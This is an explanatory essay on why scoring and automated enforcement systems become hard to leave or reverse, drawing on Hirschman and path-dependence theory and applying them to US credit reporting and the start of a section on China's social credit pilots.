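# Scoring and automated enforcement systems that are hard to leave, and what keeps them reversible

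## What makes a control system hard to leave

A scoring system collects records of what people do, turns them into a number, a grade or a place on a list, and lets other people act on the result. An automated enforcement system applies the penalty directly, so an entry in a database blocks a ticket, a loan or a licence without an official deciding the individual case. A clerk's report, a list and a fixed rule are enough for either system, without machine learning, and several of the best-known systems contain little else.

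Control systems rarely forbid people to leave. An American may lawfully stop borrowing and let their credit score lapse, but a landlord who checks scores will then find none for them, while other applicants have one. Leaving is hard because other people rely on the score, and it gets harder as more of them do.

Leaving a control system can mean exit or reversal. Exit is one person's withdrawal, by refusing to take part, closing an account or moving away, and the exit cost is whatever that person loses by it in money, services, work or freedom to travel. Reversal is the end of the whole system, brought about by its operator, a court, a legislature or an angry public. A system with a high exit cost is not necessarily permanent. In 1966 no Swedish driver could reasonably have refused to drive on the left, but in September 1967 the government switched the whole country to the right. A supermarket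 loyalty card, by contrast, is easy for any customer to give up, but no customer can abolish the scheme. High exit costs can still make reversal less likely, because courts and legislatures seldom act without pressure, and people who would lose a lot both by leaving and by complaining apply little of it.

### Exit, voice and the missing complaints

The economist Albert O. Hirschman supplied the vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, organisations and states find out that they are getting worse. Customers and members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and object by complaint, petition, protest or vote, which he called voice. When people exit, managers see revenue or membership fall but have to guess why. Voice gives managers the reason but takes the speaker time, effort and sometimes money. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment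 and so gives voice a chance to work.

Departures and complaints can each fail as signals. Hirschman asked why the Nigerian railway did not improve even as it lost freight to lorries. He concluded that the shippers who minded bad service most left first, so few people remained to complain, and the state made up the lost revenue, so the railway did not suffer from their leaving. A system that is hard to leave can therefore have a benefit, because people who cannot leave have a stronger reason to speak up. A city that nobody can afford to move out of may well receive more petitions than one that people can leave easily. Being unable to leave becomes a problem when people also suffer for speaking up.

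A dissent penalty is a loss that a system imposes on a person for voicing dissent, such as points deducted from a score for petitioning. It also hides errors from the system's operator. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred residents have wrong records, and that forty would complain without a penalty but only five would if they lost points for it. The penalty then prevents 35 of the 40 complaints but corrects none of the records. An official who relies on the complaints file will conclude that the records have improved, and might reasonably extend their use. If moving is expensive, departure figures will not reveal the problem either, because hardly anybody moves.

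*Listen Closely*, a Public Books look back at Hirschman's book after fifty years, notes his assumption that governments and firms would heed what they heard, but many do not. An operator who files away every complaint without acting on it leaves the same errors uncorrected as one who punishes the people complaining. The difference matters mainly for reversal, because a judge, a newspaper or an opposition party can take up a filed complaint years later.

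### Arthur's model of a growing lead

Missing signals explain how a bad system goes uncorrected, but not why it might be harder to undo in its tenth year than in its first. Explaining that requires the theory of path dependence, which has a loose and a strict version. The loose version holds that earlier events affect later ones, which hardly anyone would deny. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observed that the term had come to cover almost any process in which someone can find or claim increasing returns. The political scientist Paul Pierson argues for a stricter version in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He starts from Margaret Levi's definition, in which "the costs of reversal are very high" once a country has started down a track. He adds that each step makes another in the same direction more likely, because the alternatives become less attractive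 by comparison. Lock-in is the end state of this process, when turning back would require more than anyone is willing to give up.

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose article on it appeared in 1989, after six years and fourteen rewrites by the count of IIASA, the Austrian research institute that had issued the working paper. In that paper Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, has people arrive one at a time and choose, for good, between two technologies, A and B. Half of them, type R, like A better to begin with; the other half, type S, like B better; and they arrive in random order. Each earlier adopter of a technology raises what it is worth to the next person:

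| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R (aR greater than bR) | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Type S (bS greater than aS) | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB count the earlier adopters of each technology, and r and s, both positive, measure how much each of those adopters adds. A type-S person gives up B when aS + s·nA exceeds bS + s·nB. Collecting terms gives

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

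The left side is A's lead. Once it exceeds the right side, S people choose A too. R people were already choosing A, so every newcomer now adds to its lead, which can only grow. By the same steps, R people choose B once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR) / r.

In an invented example, type R people value technology A at 33 and B at 20, type S people value A at 21 and B at 30, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. S people choose A once its lead exceeds 9 / 2 = 4.5 adopters, so A wins with a lead of five. R people choose B once its lead exceeds 13 / 2 = 6.5, so B needs a lead of seven. If twenty people have taken A and fifteen have taken B, the next S person gets 21 + 40 = 61 from A and 30 + 30 = 60 from B, and takes A despite naturally preferring B. With one fewer adopter of A, the same person would take B, at 60 against 59. Each arrival is equally likely to be R or S, so the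 lead moves up or down at random until it reaches one of the two limits. A has a 7 in 12 chance of reaching its limit first, and the contest lasts 35 arrivals on average. Even an observer who knew every preference in the population could not predict which technology would win.

The bonus needed to undo the result grows as more people choose A. When twenty people have chosen A and fifteen have chosen B, a bonus of 2 for choosing B brings the next S person back. After forty-five more arrivals, all choosing A, the lead is fifty. An S person then gets 151 from A and 60 from B, so the bonus must be at least 91. Arthur's point about policy is that small subsidies can tip the contest while it is open but have no effect once it has closed, whereas a subsidy big enough to work drives the winner out altogether.

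All of this depends on increasing returns. Where popularity makes an option worse, as with hydroelectric power once builders have used up the good dam sites, Arthur shows that the market stays divided and small subsidies keep working. Both technologies can also survive if their gains from adoption stop growing at different levels. It therefore matters whether a scoring system that already has many users becomes more useful to the next user as others join, and it may well not.

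The adopters in the model are the banks, landlords, employers, railways and government offices that decide whether to ask for a score. The people scored have usually made no choice. Each new institution may bring in more records or make a bad score more painful, which makes the system harder for them to leave. Suppose, in another invented example, that someone gains 30 in privacy and peace of mind by leaving a scoring system and loses 8 for every institution that demands a score. With n such institutions, leaving is worth 30 − 8n. With three institutions that comes to 6, and the person leaves. With four it comes to −2, and the person stays. The fourth institution can change the decision even if it is a minor one and the person's preferences stay the same.

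In the same calculation with six institutions, a person who leaves has a net loss of 18. Three of the six would have to drop the score before leaving became feasible again, so reforming one institution at a time can go quite far without freeing anyone. Real losses are less regular. If one decent landlord does not ask for scores, it may hardly matter that all the others do, so a single holdout in each trade could do more to keep leaving possible than a general reduction in the number of institutions that use scores.

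### Why politics is slower to turn back

Pierson takes from Arthur's later work four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning by use, gains from doing what others do, and the expectation that an option will last. They fit a government database fairly well. The database is expensive to build but cheap to extend, and clerks get used to it. An agency gains more from connecting to it if others already have, and an office that expects it to exist in ten years writes its procedures around it. A given database could have grown in this way, but the conditions alone don't prove that it did.

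Pierson then argues that politics is more prone to the process than markets are. A worker with an annoying boss can look for another job alone, but a citizen who objects to a law needs many others to act too, and will hesitate to start unless they seem likely to join. Political rules also bind people who disapprove of them, ultimately by force, so leaving is often unavailable or ruinous. People in office can rewrite the rules in their own favour, until a modest advantage grows so large that opponents stop contesting it. Problems are also harder to see in politics, because nothing like a price reveals them, many steps separate a decision from its result, and people tend to accept the facts that suit what they already believe.

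On this account, there are further obstacles to reversing a control system. A firm with a poor product loses customers to a better one, but a public registry has no competitor for its users to switch to. Politicians plan for the short term, and the benefits of dismantling a system tend to arrive after they have left office. Most constitutions and parliamentary procedures also favour whatever is already in place.

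The argument about power seems the strongest one for control systems, because it has no real counterpart in the typewriter case. A score or a list can be applied to the people who would campaign against it. But power can also make a system easier to leave, a point to which Pierson gives less room. An operator with undisputed authority, unlike a typewriter manufacturer, can end a system overnight, as the Swedish government did with driving on the left.

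### The quarrel over the keyboard

Most of the dispute about whether lock-in happens at all has been about keyboards, an example the economic historian Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error because its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. QWERTY's lead was still tiny at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had hardly more than 5,000 machines with this keyboard. Rival machines without typebars, which could not jam in that way, offered a more sensible layout. Touch typing followed, and its teachers adapted it to the Remington layout from the outset. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

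David gives three reasons why a keyboard layout becomes hard to leave. A typewriter is worth more to an employer if typists already know its keyboard, the overall cost of using a layout falls as the layout spreads, and a typist cannot cheaply unlearn one. Because of the third, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, since retraining typists was becoming more expensive while refitting factories was becoming cheaper. David concludes that competition had settled on the "wrong system". As evidence, he cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who retrained on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak and a colleague in 1932, repaid the cost within ten days of full-time work.

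*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputes the story that typists are locked in to an inferior keyboard. It reviews the typing experiments and the ergonomic literature and finds "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies that it cites put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent in speed, well below the 20 to 40 per cent in the Apple advertisement that David quotes. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) finds that QWERTY and its French and German variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time. This weakens the idea that the layout was an accident, but leaves open how well it suits present needs. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce lock-in in laboratory markets, but participants never stuck with an inferior product. They concluded that "the danger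 lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three situations that the literature tends to run together. In the first, the past shapes the present but nobody loses, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because of a youthful whim. In the second, someone buys the machine that looks best and learns years later that another would have served better. They have reason for regret but made no avoidable mistake. In the third, people knew or could have known of a better option, and could have taken it and benefited overall, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis see a real failure only in this third case, which they call remediable.

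Liebowitz and Margolis expect remediable failures to be rare in markets, because a known improvement is a chance to make money. In Arthur's example, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B becomes better once enough people use it. Liebowitz and Margolis recast this as two towns competing for firms. With a hundred firms expected, the landowner in town B can afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early ones, because the later ones will pay higher rents. The landowner in town A can afford only 1,450, so town B wins despite its bad start. They also cite home video recorders as a case where an early lead was not enough. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months of launching there because VHS recorded for longer.

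In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) answers the critics by charging them with circular reasoning. They argue, he says, that firms would have switched to a better keyboard if one existed, so the fact that firms have not switched shows that none exists. An article from *The Economist*, reprinted by the Independent Institute, comes close to this when it infers that the standard is efficient because no trained typist gains by switching. A standard that suits each typist, given everybody else's habits, may still not suit typists as a whole. David also asks why only one side should have to measure anything, since a critic who holds that the actual outcome is close to the best one also needs an estimate of the best one.

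Pierson's reply bears more directly on control systems. The remedies Liebowitz and Margolis rely on are patents, land ownership and investors who can wait, but nobody can patent a better court procedure or buy shares in abolishing a blacklist. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". They seem to be right about the keyboard, since an advantage of a few per cent would take a long time to make up for the hours spent retraining. But the keyboard is a mild case, because no manufacturer ever fined typists for using Dvorak.

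### When persistence counts as lock-in

The critics' distinction sets a demanding test, because a system's survival is weak evidence that it is hard to leave. Speed limits have lasted for generations, and most drivers would probably vote to keep them. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol as strong evidence for his theory. She followed 58 large American voluntary associations from the 1830s onward and found that 26 of them still enrolled at least one per cent of the population (or half that for groups open to one sex). But associations can survive because their members like them, and a count of survivors does not distinguish that from increasing returns.

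A system counts here as self-entrenching only if its own operation makes it harder to leave or abolish. A score qualifies if landlords ask for it because employers already do, and a list qualifies if it silences the people who would have petitioned against it. A stiff penalty that stays the same for twenty years does not qualify, however cruel, and neither does a minister's decision to double it, which another minister can undo. The case is less clear if agencies lobby for a wider list because they have built their procedures around the existing one. A minister who gives in has formally made a free decision, but the system's own use created the lobby, so this does seem to count. There must also be a workable alternative, a condition that also comes from Liebowitz and Margolis, because otherwise the system may persist merely because nobody has thought of anything better.

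David would add the condition that the people who chose the path gave no serious weight to the consequences that later matter. Control systems can meet this condition even though governments and companies build them on purpose. An office may design a list to collect debts without considering what happens once two dozen other offices consult it.

Writers on AI also use "lock-in" for some feature of the world that stays fixed for centuries or longer. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill wrote of "persistent path dependence", meaning that events in the near future, which could go either way, may settle the course of the world for a very long time. One fear is of a government whose AI watches and enforces without tiring or changing sides. Persistent path dependence resembles Arthur's model, and there is some evidence from China that AI helps a regime last, but nobody has observed lock-in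 lasting centuries. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, use "AI lock-in" differently, for people relying on AI so heavily that they lose the skills to manage without it. This dependence could grow without anyone being scored or punished.

Applying the theory to a particular system means asking what people lose by leaving and what penalties, if any, they face for dissent. The first answer should name a concrete loss, such as a flight, a flat or a job, and say who bears it, since a rich person can often pay to avoid what a poor one cannot. The second should identify penalties that follow from a complaint, a petition or a protest, and should not include complaints that were merely ignored.

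It is difficult to establish whether a system becomes harder to leave as it is used, because this takes evidence from at least two dates and a reason to think that use caused the change. Many accounts of scoring systems describe only a single moment, usually an alarming one, so they don't provide that evidence. Another question is what, if anything, reversed the system. A court order, an expiry date, a policy change and street protests are very different reasons for a reversal, and so is an operator quietly letting the system lapse because it never worked.

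## Credit files and scores in the United States

A credit file is a record of how one person has borrowed and repaid. Private companies keep these files in the United States, and Equifax, Experian and TransUnion produce most of the reports that lenders read. A credit score is a number that a company calculates from the file to rank people by how likely they are to fall behind on a new loan. No law requires anyone to have a file or a score, but by the end of 2020 about 97 per cent of American adults had a file, and landlords, insurers and employers, as well as banks, were consulting them.

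*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) traces credit reporting to the nineteenth century, when firms sold local merchants lists of customers who did not pay. In 1970 the country still had 2,250 local and regional bureaus. Card lending grew rapidly over the next two decades, and the industry consolidated into the three national bureaus.

### How a file becomes a score

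A credit file starts with reports from lenders. When someone opens a credit card, the bank sends the bureaus the card's limit and balance, usually once a month, and reports any late payment. The bank does not need the customer's permission, and no law requires it to report. It reports largely because it wants to see what other lenders have reported. Bureaus in many countries encourage this by showing more data to lenders who contribute (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016, *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*). Each bank that joins makes the files more useful to the next, which is the condition under which Arthur's model applies.

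The bureau matches these reports to a person by name, address and Social Security number. It adds bankruptcies from court records, debts in collection, and a log of the person's applications for credit. It does not include income or savings, so someone who has paid cash for everything for forty years looks the same in the file as someone who has never earned a wage.

To build a score, a modeller takes a large sample of old files and checks which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a new loan within the next 24 months. A regression estimates how strongly each item in the files predicted that outcome, and the modeller converts the estimates into points. The best-known score comes from the Fair Isaac Corporation, or FICO, and runs from 300 to 850. FICO gives the approximate weights as 35 per cent for payment history, 30 for amounts owed, 15 for the length of the history, 10 for new credit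 and 10 for the mix of accounts. The formula stays fixed until the company issues a new version.

Lenders use credit scores to set a cut-off for approving loans, as in this invented example. Suppose that at a score of 620, nine borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and that these odds double with every 40 points, to 18 to 1 at 660 and 36 to 1 at 700. A lender that earns $300 on each loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on each default needs odds of 20 to 1 to break even, so it sets its cut-off at about 666. It rejects an applicant with a score of 660, although 18 of every 19 people with that score would repay.

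### From loans to flats and jobs

FICO introduced its general-purpose score in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders, told lenders to use it. Lenders that wanted to resell loans to them now needed a score for every borrower. Car and home insurers built separate scores from the same credit files during the 1990s, after finding that credit records helped to predict claims. Landlords, electricity companies and mobile phone companies also began to check the files before signing contracts.

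Insurers, employers and landlords mostly needed no new legislation to start using credit reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) already allowed bureaus to sell reports for lending, insurance, hiring and other transactions that the consumer initiates. Because the bureaus already had the files, a landlord could buy a report for a few dollars. This fits Pierson's observation about institutions that are expensive to build and cheap to extend.

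Employers receive a version of the credit file that includes accounts, payment history and bankruptcies but omits the score and date of birth. In a national survey that Dobbie and colleagues cite, 52 per cent of respondents nonetheless said that employers typically use credit scores in hiring. The same paper cites surveys by an association of personnel managers showing that the share of employers who ran background checks on at least some candidates rose from 25 per cent in 1998 to 60 per cent in 2010. OnLabor's *Credit Checks in Employment* puts the share who check credit at just over half, and adds that there is no clear evidence that credit history indicates how well someone will do a job.

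### What people without a score lose

Consumers cannot have a credit bureau close their file. The closest option is a freeze, free since 2018, which stops new lenders from seeing the file until the consumer lifts it. Most lenders will not deal with someone who keeps a freeze on permanently. The alternative is to stop borrowing and wait for the score to lapse, because FICO does not calculate one without some account activity in the past six months.

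*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) puts the number of adults who had no credit file in December 2010 at 13.5 million. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, had estimated about 26 million, which became the standard figure. The CFPB called these people "credit invisible", and used "unscored" for people whose files are too thin or too old to produce a score. According to the 2025 paper, the original sample left out people whose only records were deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

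| Share of US adults, per cent | 2010, first estimate | 2010, revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a score | 80.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| File too old to score | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| File too thin to score | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| No file | 11.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

The correction makes little difference to someone deciding whether to leave the credit system. It moved millions of people from "no file" to "file but no score", and lenders have no score for either group. It lowered the share of adults without a score in 2010 only slightly, from 19.3 to 18.5 per cent. By 2020 the share was 12.5 per cent, or about 32 million people, of whom 7 million had no file.

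The closest thing to a count of people who have left the credit system is the number of adults with old files, who once used credit but have no recent activity. There were about 18 million of them in 2010 and 15 million in 2020. Nobody knows how many chose to stop borrowing and how many are elderly, ill or broke, though deliberate refusal is probably rare.

People who leave the credit system mainly lose access to ordinary loans. NASCUS's *CFPB Corrects Invisible Count as Millions Struggle to Shake Credit Limbo* (2025), from the association of state credit union supervisors, reports that lenders tend to reject unscored applicants because they have too little data to judge them. A few lenders will review rent receipts and utility bills by hand, which takes longer. A landlord may want a bigger deposit or a guarantor. Someone rich enough to buy a house outright can manage without a score, but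 someone on an ordinary wage who leaves the system usually gives up buying a house.

### Disputes and expiry dates

Under the FCRA, anyone can get a free copy of their report and dispute an item in it. The bureau then has 30 days (45 in some cases) to investigate, and must correct or delete whatever it cannot verify. The bureau usually just forwards the complaint to the lender as a short code and accepts the reply, so the lender that supplied the item decides whether it was wrong. The Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012 that one consumer in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and that about one in twenty had errors serious enough to make a loan more expensive.

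Complaining does not lower a person's credit score, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants worse for using their rights under consumer credit law in good faith. There is a small exception for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. An applicant who is disputing $1,000 or more of bad accounts goes to slower manual review. The rule exists because people once used disputes to hide bad debts from the software, but it also delays people with honest disputes.

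The other protection is that old records expire. The FCRA requires bureaus to drop late payments, defaults and collection items after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. It allows exceptions for loans of $150,000 or more and jobs paying at least $75,000, sums that Congress has not raised in decades, although the bureaus generally delete old items for everyone. European judges have gone further on insolvency records by stopping private agencies from keeping them longer than the public register does. Even someone with a bad record can therefore regain a clean file without anybody's consent, provided that they avoid new negative entries for long enough.

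### What happened when records disappeared

Expiry dates also let economists measure the effect of a bad record, because the record is removed on a known date while the person stays the same. Dobbie and colleagues compared people who had filed for two types of bankruptcy. Chapter 7 filers give up their non-exempt assets, and the record stays on file for ten years. Chapter 13 filers repay part of their debts over three to five years, and the bureaus voluntarily remove the record after seven. At seven years, Chapter 13 filers therefore lose the bankruptcy flag while Chapter 7 filers keep it. The study compared how the two groups' outcomes changed after that point, using Equifax data on about 300,000 people and Social Security earnings records for 3.5 million. The groups' outcomes had moved in parallel beforehand, which makes the comparison credible.

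Credit scores immediately rose by 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, on a base of $2,784, and card balances were $781 higher. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points within a year. Employment barely changed, with a best estimate of a 0.2 percentage point gain after three years. The data rule out gains of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4 per cent in earnings.

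The study's explanation is that bankruptcy predicts trouble with loans and very little else. Some people's bankruptcy flags had recently come off their credit files, so new lenders could no longer see the bankruptcies, though the researchers could. These people were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card than people with the same credit score and no bankruptcy. The two groups were equally likely to be employed three years later, to within 0.02 percentage points.

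Bos and colleagues found something quite different in Sweden. Swedish registries keep a default on file for three years, but until October 2003 they deleted old defaults only on 31 December, so a person who defaulted in February 2000 expected to carry the mark until the end of 2003. A computer upgrade then allowed deletion exactly three years after each default. Someone who defaulted in February 2001 carried the mark for eight months less than someone who had defaulted a year earlier, while people who defaulted late in either year saw little or no change. The study compared early with late defaulters across the two years, before and after deletion. Its sample was 15,232 people who had used pawnbrokers, only 43 per cent of whom had been in full employment.

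Earlier deletion raised the chance of being employed by about 3 percentage points. Wages rose by roughly $1,000 for each year without the mark, about 7 per cent of average earnings in the sample. Borrowing rose by only about a quarter as much. Employers seem to have been responsible for the rise in employment. They could see that a person had at least one default but not how many, while banks could see the number. Credit rose only for people who had many defaults deleted, but employment rose about equally for people with many and with few.

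Several differences between the countries could explain the different employment results. Dobbie and colleagues point to the rarity of bad records in Sweden. In 2008 fewer than 1 per cent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and a similarly small share on other loans, whereas 20.8 per cent of American households were late on some debt in 2007. An employer who rejected every American applicant with a bad record would turn away about a fifth of them. The records were also three years old in Sweden and seven in the United States, and the Swedish pawnshop customers, at the edge of the labour market, had more to gain than a typical American bankrupt. The American result should not be applied to recent defaults, which might still keep someone from getting a job.

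Both studies looked only at people whose records disappeared, so neither could detect harm to anyone else. A change in Chile made it possible to test for this. In February 2012 its Congress made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of everyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total, a group of 2.8 million people, or 21 per cent of adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, had data on every bank borrower in the country. They trained a machine-learning model to predict defaults with and without the deleted records, to approximate what a bank could work out before and after the deletion. They then compared the two predictions to identify which borrowers looked safer after the deletion and which looked riskier.

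People who looked safer borrowed 11.8 per cent more over the next six months, and people who looked riskier borrowed 6.4 per cent less. Out of every hundred borrowers, about 16 borrowed some 17,000 pesos more each and 53 borrowed some 14,000 less each, so total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent, or about $40 million. The typical interest rate on small loans rose from 26 per cent to just over 31 per cent and later to nearly 35, but rates on large loans did not change.

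Chile's deletion of default records hurt borrowers who had no defaults but otherwise resembled defaulters, because a clean record no longer set them apart. These borrowers were on the whole poorer and took smaller loans. Seth Zimmerman, one of the study's co-authors, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". That is a fair account of the effect on loans, but the study did not measure jobs or housing, where people whose defaults were deleted may have gained more. Its method also assumes that the banks' own predictions changed in the same way as the model's. The relief was brief, since within three years nearly as many Chileans had defaults on file as before.

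A smaller American purge in 2017 had similar effects. The bureaus removed all public records except bankruptcies, and card limits rose by 6 per cent for people who lost a record. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* also finds that credit moved away from people with clean files in markets where such records had been common. The lending results from the different countries are therefore compatible. Deleting a record helps the person it belonged to, but deleting a great many at once reduces credit for others. China's narrower amnesty of 2025 and 2026 covered only small overdue debts that the borrower had repaid.

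### Taking credit reports out of hiring

If employers can learn almost nothing from a bankruptcy, a ban on their credit checks should do them little harm and might help people with bad credit files. Mondaq's *No Credit, No Problem* (2026) counts New York as the eleventh state with such a ban. New York's law took effect on 18 April 2026 and forbids employers to request or use an applicant's credit history, although Morgan Lewis' *New York State to Prohibit Employers’ Use of Consumer Credit Information* (2026) notes several narrow exemptions.

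The earlier bans on employer credit checks had mixed effects. Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, found that employment rose by about 2 to 3 per cent in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. Employers then asked for more education and experience in job advertisements, and people with middling-to-low scores, people under 22 and Black workers did relatively worse. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans cut the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. They argue that a ban does most harm to people for whom the forbidden information was more accurate than what replaces it. For example, an applicant who pays bills on time but attended a school the employer doesn't know loses the best evidence in their favour.

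Other researchers disagree. In one study that Dobbie and colleagues review, the job-finding rate rose by 25 per cent after the bans among unemployed people who had struggled to pay their bills. Dobbie and colleagues' own estimate, for people with bankruptcies, is close to zero. They also warn that most of the bans came just before, during or soon after the 2008 recession, which makes it hard to separate a law's effect from that of a collapsing local economy. The harm to Black applicants is plausible and worrying, but the evidence for it has the same weakness as the evidence for the benefits.

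### Medical debt and the mortgage score, 2025 and 2026

Medical bills are the most disputed items in the files. Patients rarely choose the debt, and insurers and hospitals often get the amount wrong. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, argues that medical debts should not be in the files, citing studies in which they have little or no value for predicting repayment (NCLC, 2025). The bureaus voluntarily dropped repaid medical debts in 2022 and those under $500 in 2023, but about 15 million people still had medical debt on file.

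On 7 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the CFPB issued a rule to remove the remaining medical debts from credit reports. A credit union association and the bureaus' trade body sued, and the CFPB switched sides after the change of administration. CFPB's *Prohibition on Creditors and Consumer Reporting Agencies Concerning Medical Information (Regulation V)* (2025) records that a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule on 11 July 2025 "upon the joint request of the Bureau and the plaintiffs". The judge held in *Cornerstone Credit Union League v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) that the FCRA allows bureaus to report medical debts as long as a code hides the patient's treatment, so an agency cannot forbid it, though Congress could.

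The dispute then moved to the states. By the NCLC's count, fifteen states and the District of Columbia limited the reporting of medical debt by September 2026. The CFPB has tried to stop these limits as well. In October 2025 it issued an interpretation that federal law generally overrides state rules on credit reports (*Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws*, 2025). Such interpretations do not bind judges, so the state laws may survive.

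Bills to ban medical debts from credit reports failed in Wyoming and South Dakota despite some Republican support. WBHM's *Trump punted on medical debt protection* describes lobbying against such measures in several states by debt collectors, banks and the credit reporting industry. In Indiana, state senator Fady Qaddoura left credit reports out of a medical debt bill, telling KFF Health News that one provision should not cause the others to fail. The credit reporting system has created its own defenders among the firms that use the files, which meets part of the test for self-entrenchment, although other bills have passed despite their opposition.

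Mortgage scores are the clearest case of path dependence, and lenders are the ones locked in. The three bureaus launched VantageScore, a rival to FICO, in 2006, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept requiring FICO versions that were already ageing. Lenders had built their software and price tables around those versions, and investors in mortgage bonds had years of data on how loans with each FICO score performed. In 2018 Congress ordered a process for considering other scores, and in 2022 the housing regulator approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO model. The regulator did not announce until July 2025 that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies.

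FICO had raised its wholesale price per score from $3.50 to $4.95 in a year, which a seller can do when its customers have nowhere else to go. In October 2025 it offered to sell scores directly to the firms that assemble mortgage reports, bypassing the bureaus that own its rival. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect such competition, since somebody stood to profit from ending the monopoly, but it took nineteen years and a regulator's permission.

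More competition between credit-scoring companies does not make it easier for a borrower to leave the system. VantageScore can score people with shorter credit histories than FICO requires. This helps someone with little credit history who wants a mortgage, but it also leaves fewer people without scores, so landlords and lenders have even less reason to plan for applicants who lack one.

### Lock-in or a service people want

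There is a strong case that credit scores are useful in lending. Credit records let borrowers with clean histories get cheaper loans, and when Chile's Congress had such records removed, poorer Chileans paid more. Defenders of the American system also say it brought loans to people whom banks had long turned away, including minorities. Most adults with a score have chosen to borrow, and credit cards are convenient. A vote to abolish the files would probably fail even if voters had no fear of the bureaus.

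The same defence is weak for hiring. Bankruptcies do not seem to predict job performance in the United States, yet about half of employers check credit reports, apparently because the reports are available and cheap. Credit checks can also hinder a person's recovery, since people without jobs struggle to pay their debts, and unpaid debts make it harder to get a job. In a March 2016 draft, Bos and colleagues warned of this "negative spiral". The Swedish results support the concern, but the American results support it only weakly.

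The evidence is less clear on whether leaving has become harder over time. Scored adults rose from 81.6 to 87.5 per cent of the population between 2010 and 2020, but Kambara notes that the share of households without a bank account fell over roughly the same period, so the growth may reflect wider access to banking rather than pressure to take part. More employers ran credit checks in 2010 than in 1998, but eleven states have since restricted the practice. No survey tracks from decade to decade how often unscored people are refused, or how much more they pay in deposits and higher prices. Leaving is certainly hard, and probably harder than in the 1980s, when a mortgage did not yet depend on a score, but the evidence for the past fifteen years is mixed.

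People have changed credit reporting more by complaining than by giving up credit. Credit reporting accounts for the large majority of complaints to the CFPB, and people can file them without having to stop borrowing or risk their score. In 2017 the bureaus removed most court judgments and many tax liens from credit files because those records could not meet stricter standards for matching records to people. The bureaus had agreed to the standards in a settlement with more than thirty state attorneys general, who had been investigating complaints about errors.

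## City scoring pilots in China

The Chinese government does not give every citizen a score for good behaviour, though many people outside China believe it does. A single score for individuals was never part of the plan, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, an analysis by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an outline for building a "social credit system" by 2020, and much foreign coverage gave the impression that one integrated system would start in 2020. Sesame Credit, a trust rating that the internet company Alibaba created for its customers, added to the confusion. It became so common that people often mistook it for the state's rating, but the government had kept the technology companies out of its own system because it feared side effects and a backlash.

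Chinese policy documents use "credit" to mean honesty and obedience to the law as well as borrowing, so "social credit" has become a label for four kinds of system. Courts and ministries keep blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law. The state runs a financial credit register similar to the American credit bureaus. Technology firms use algorithms to predict which customers will repay. Some city governments record residents' behaviour and reward or punish them for it. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a 2024 article by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas that draws these distinctions.

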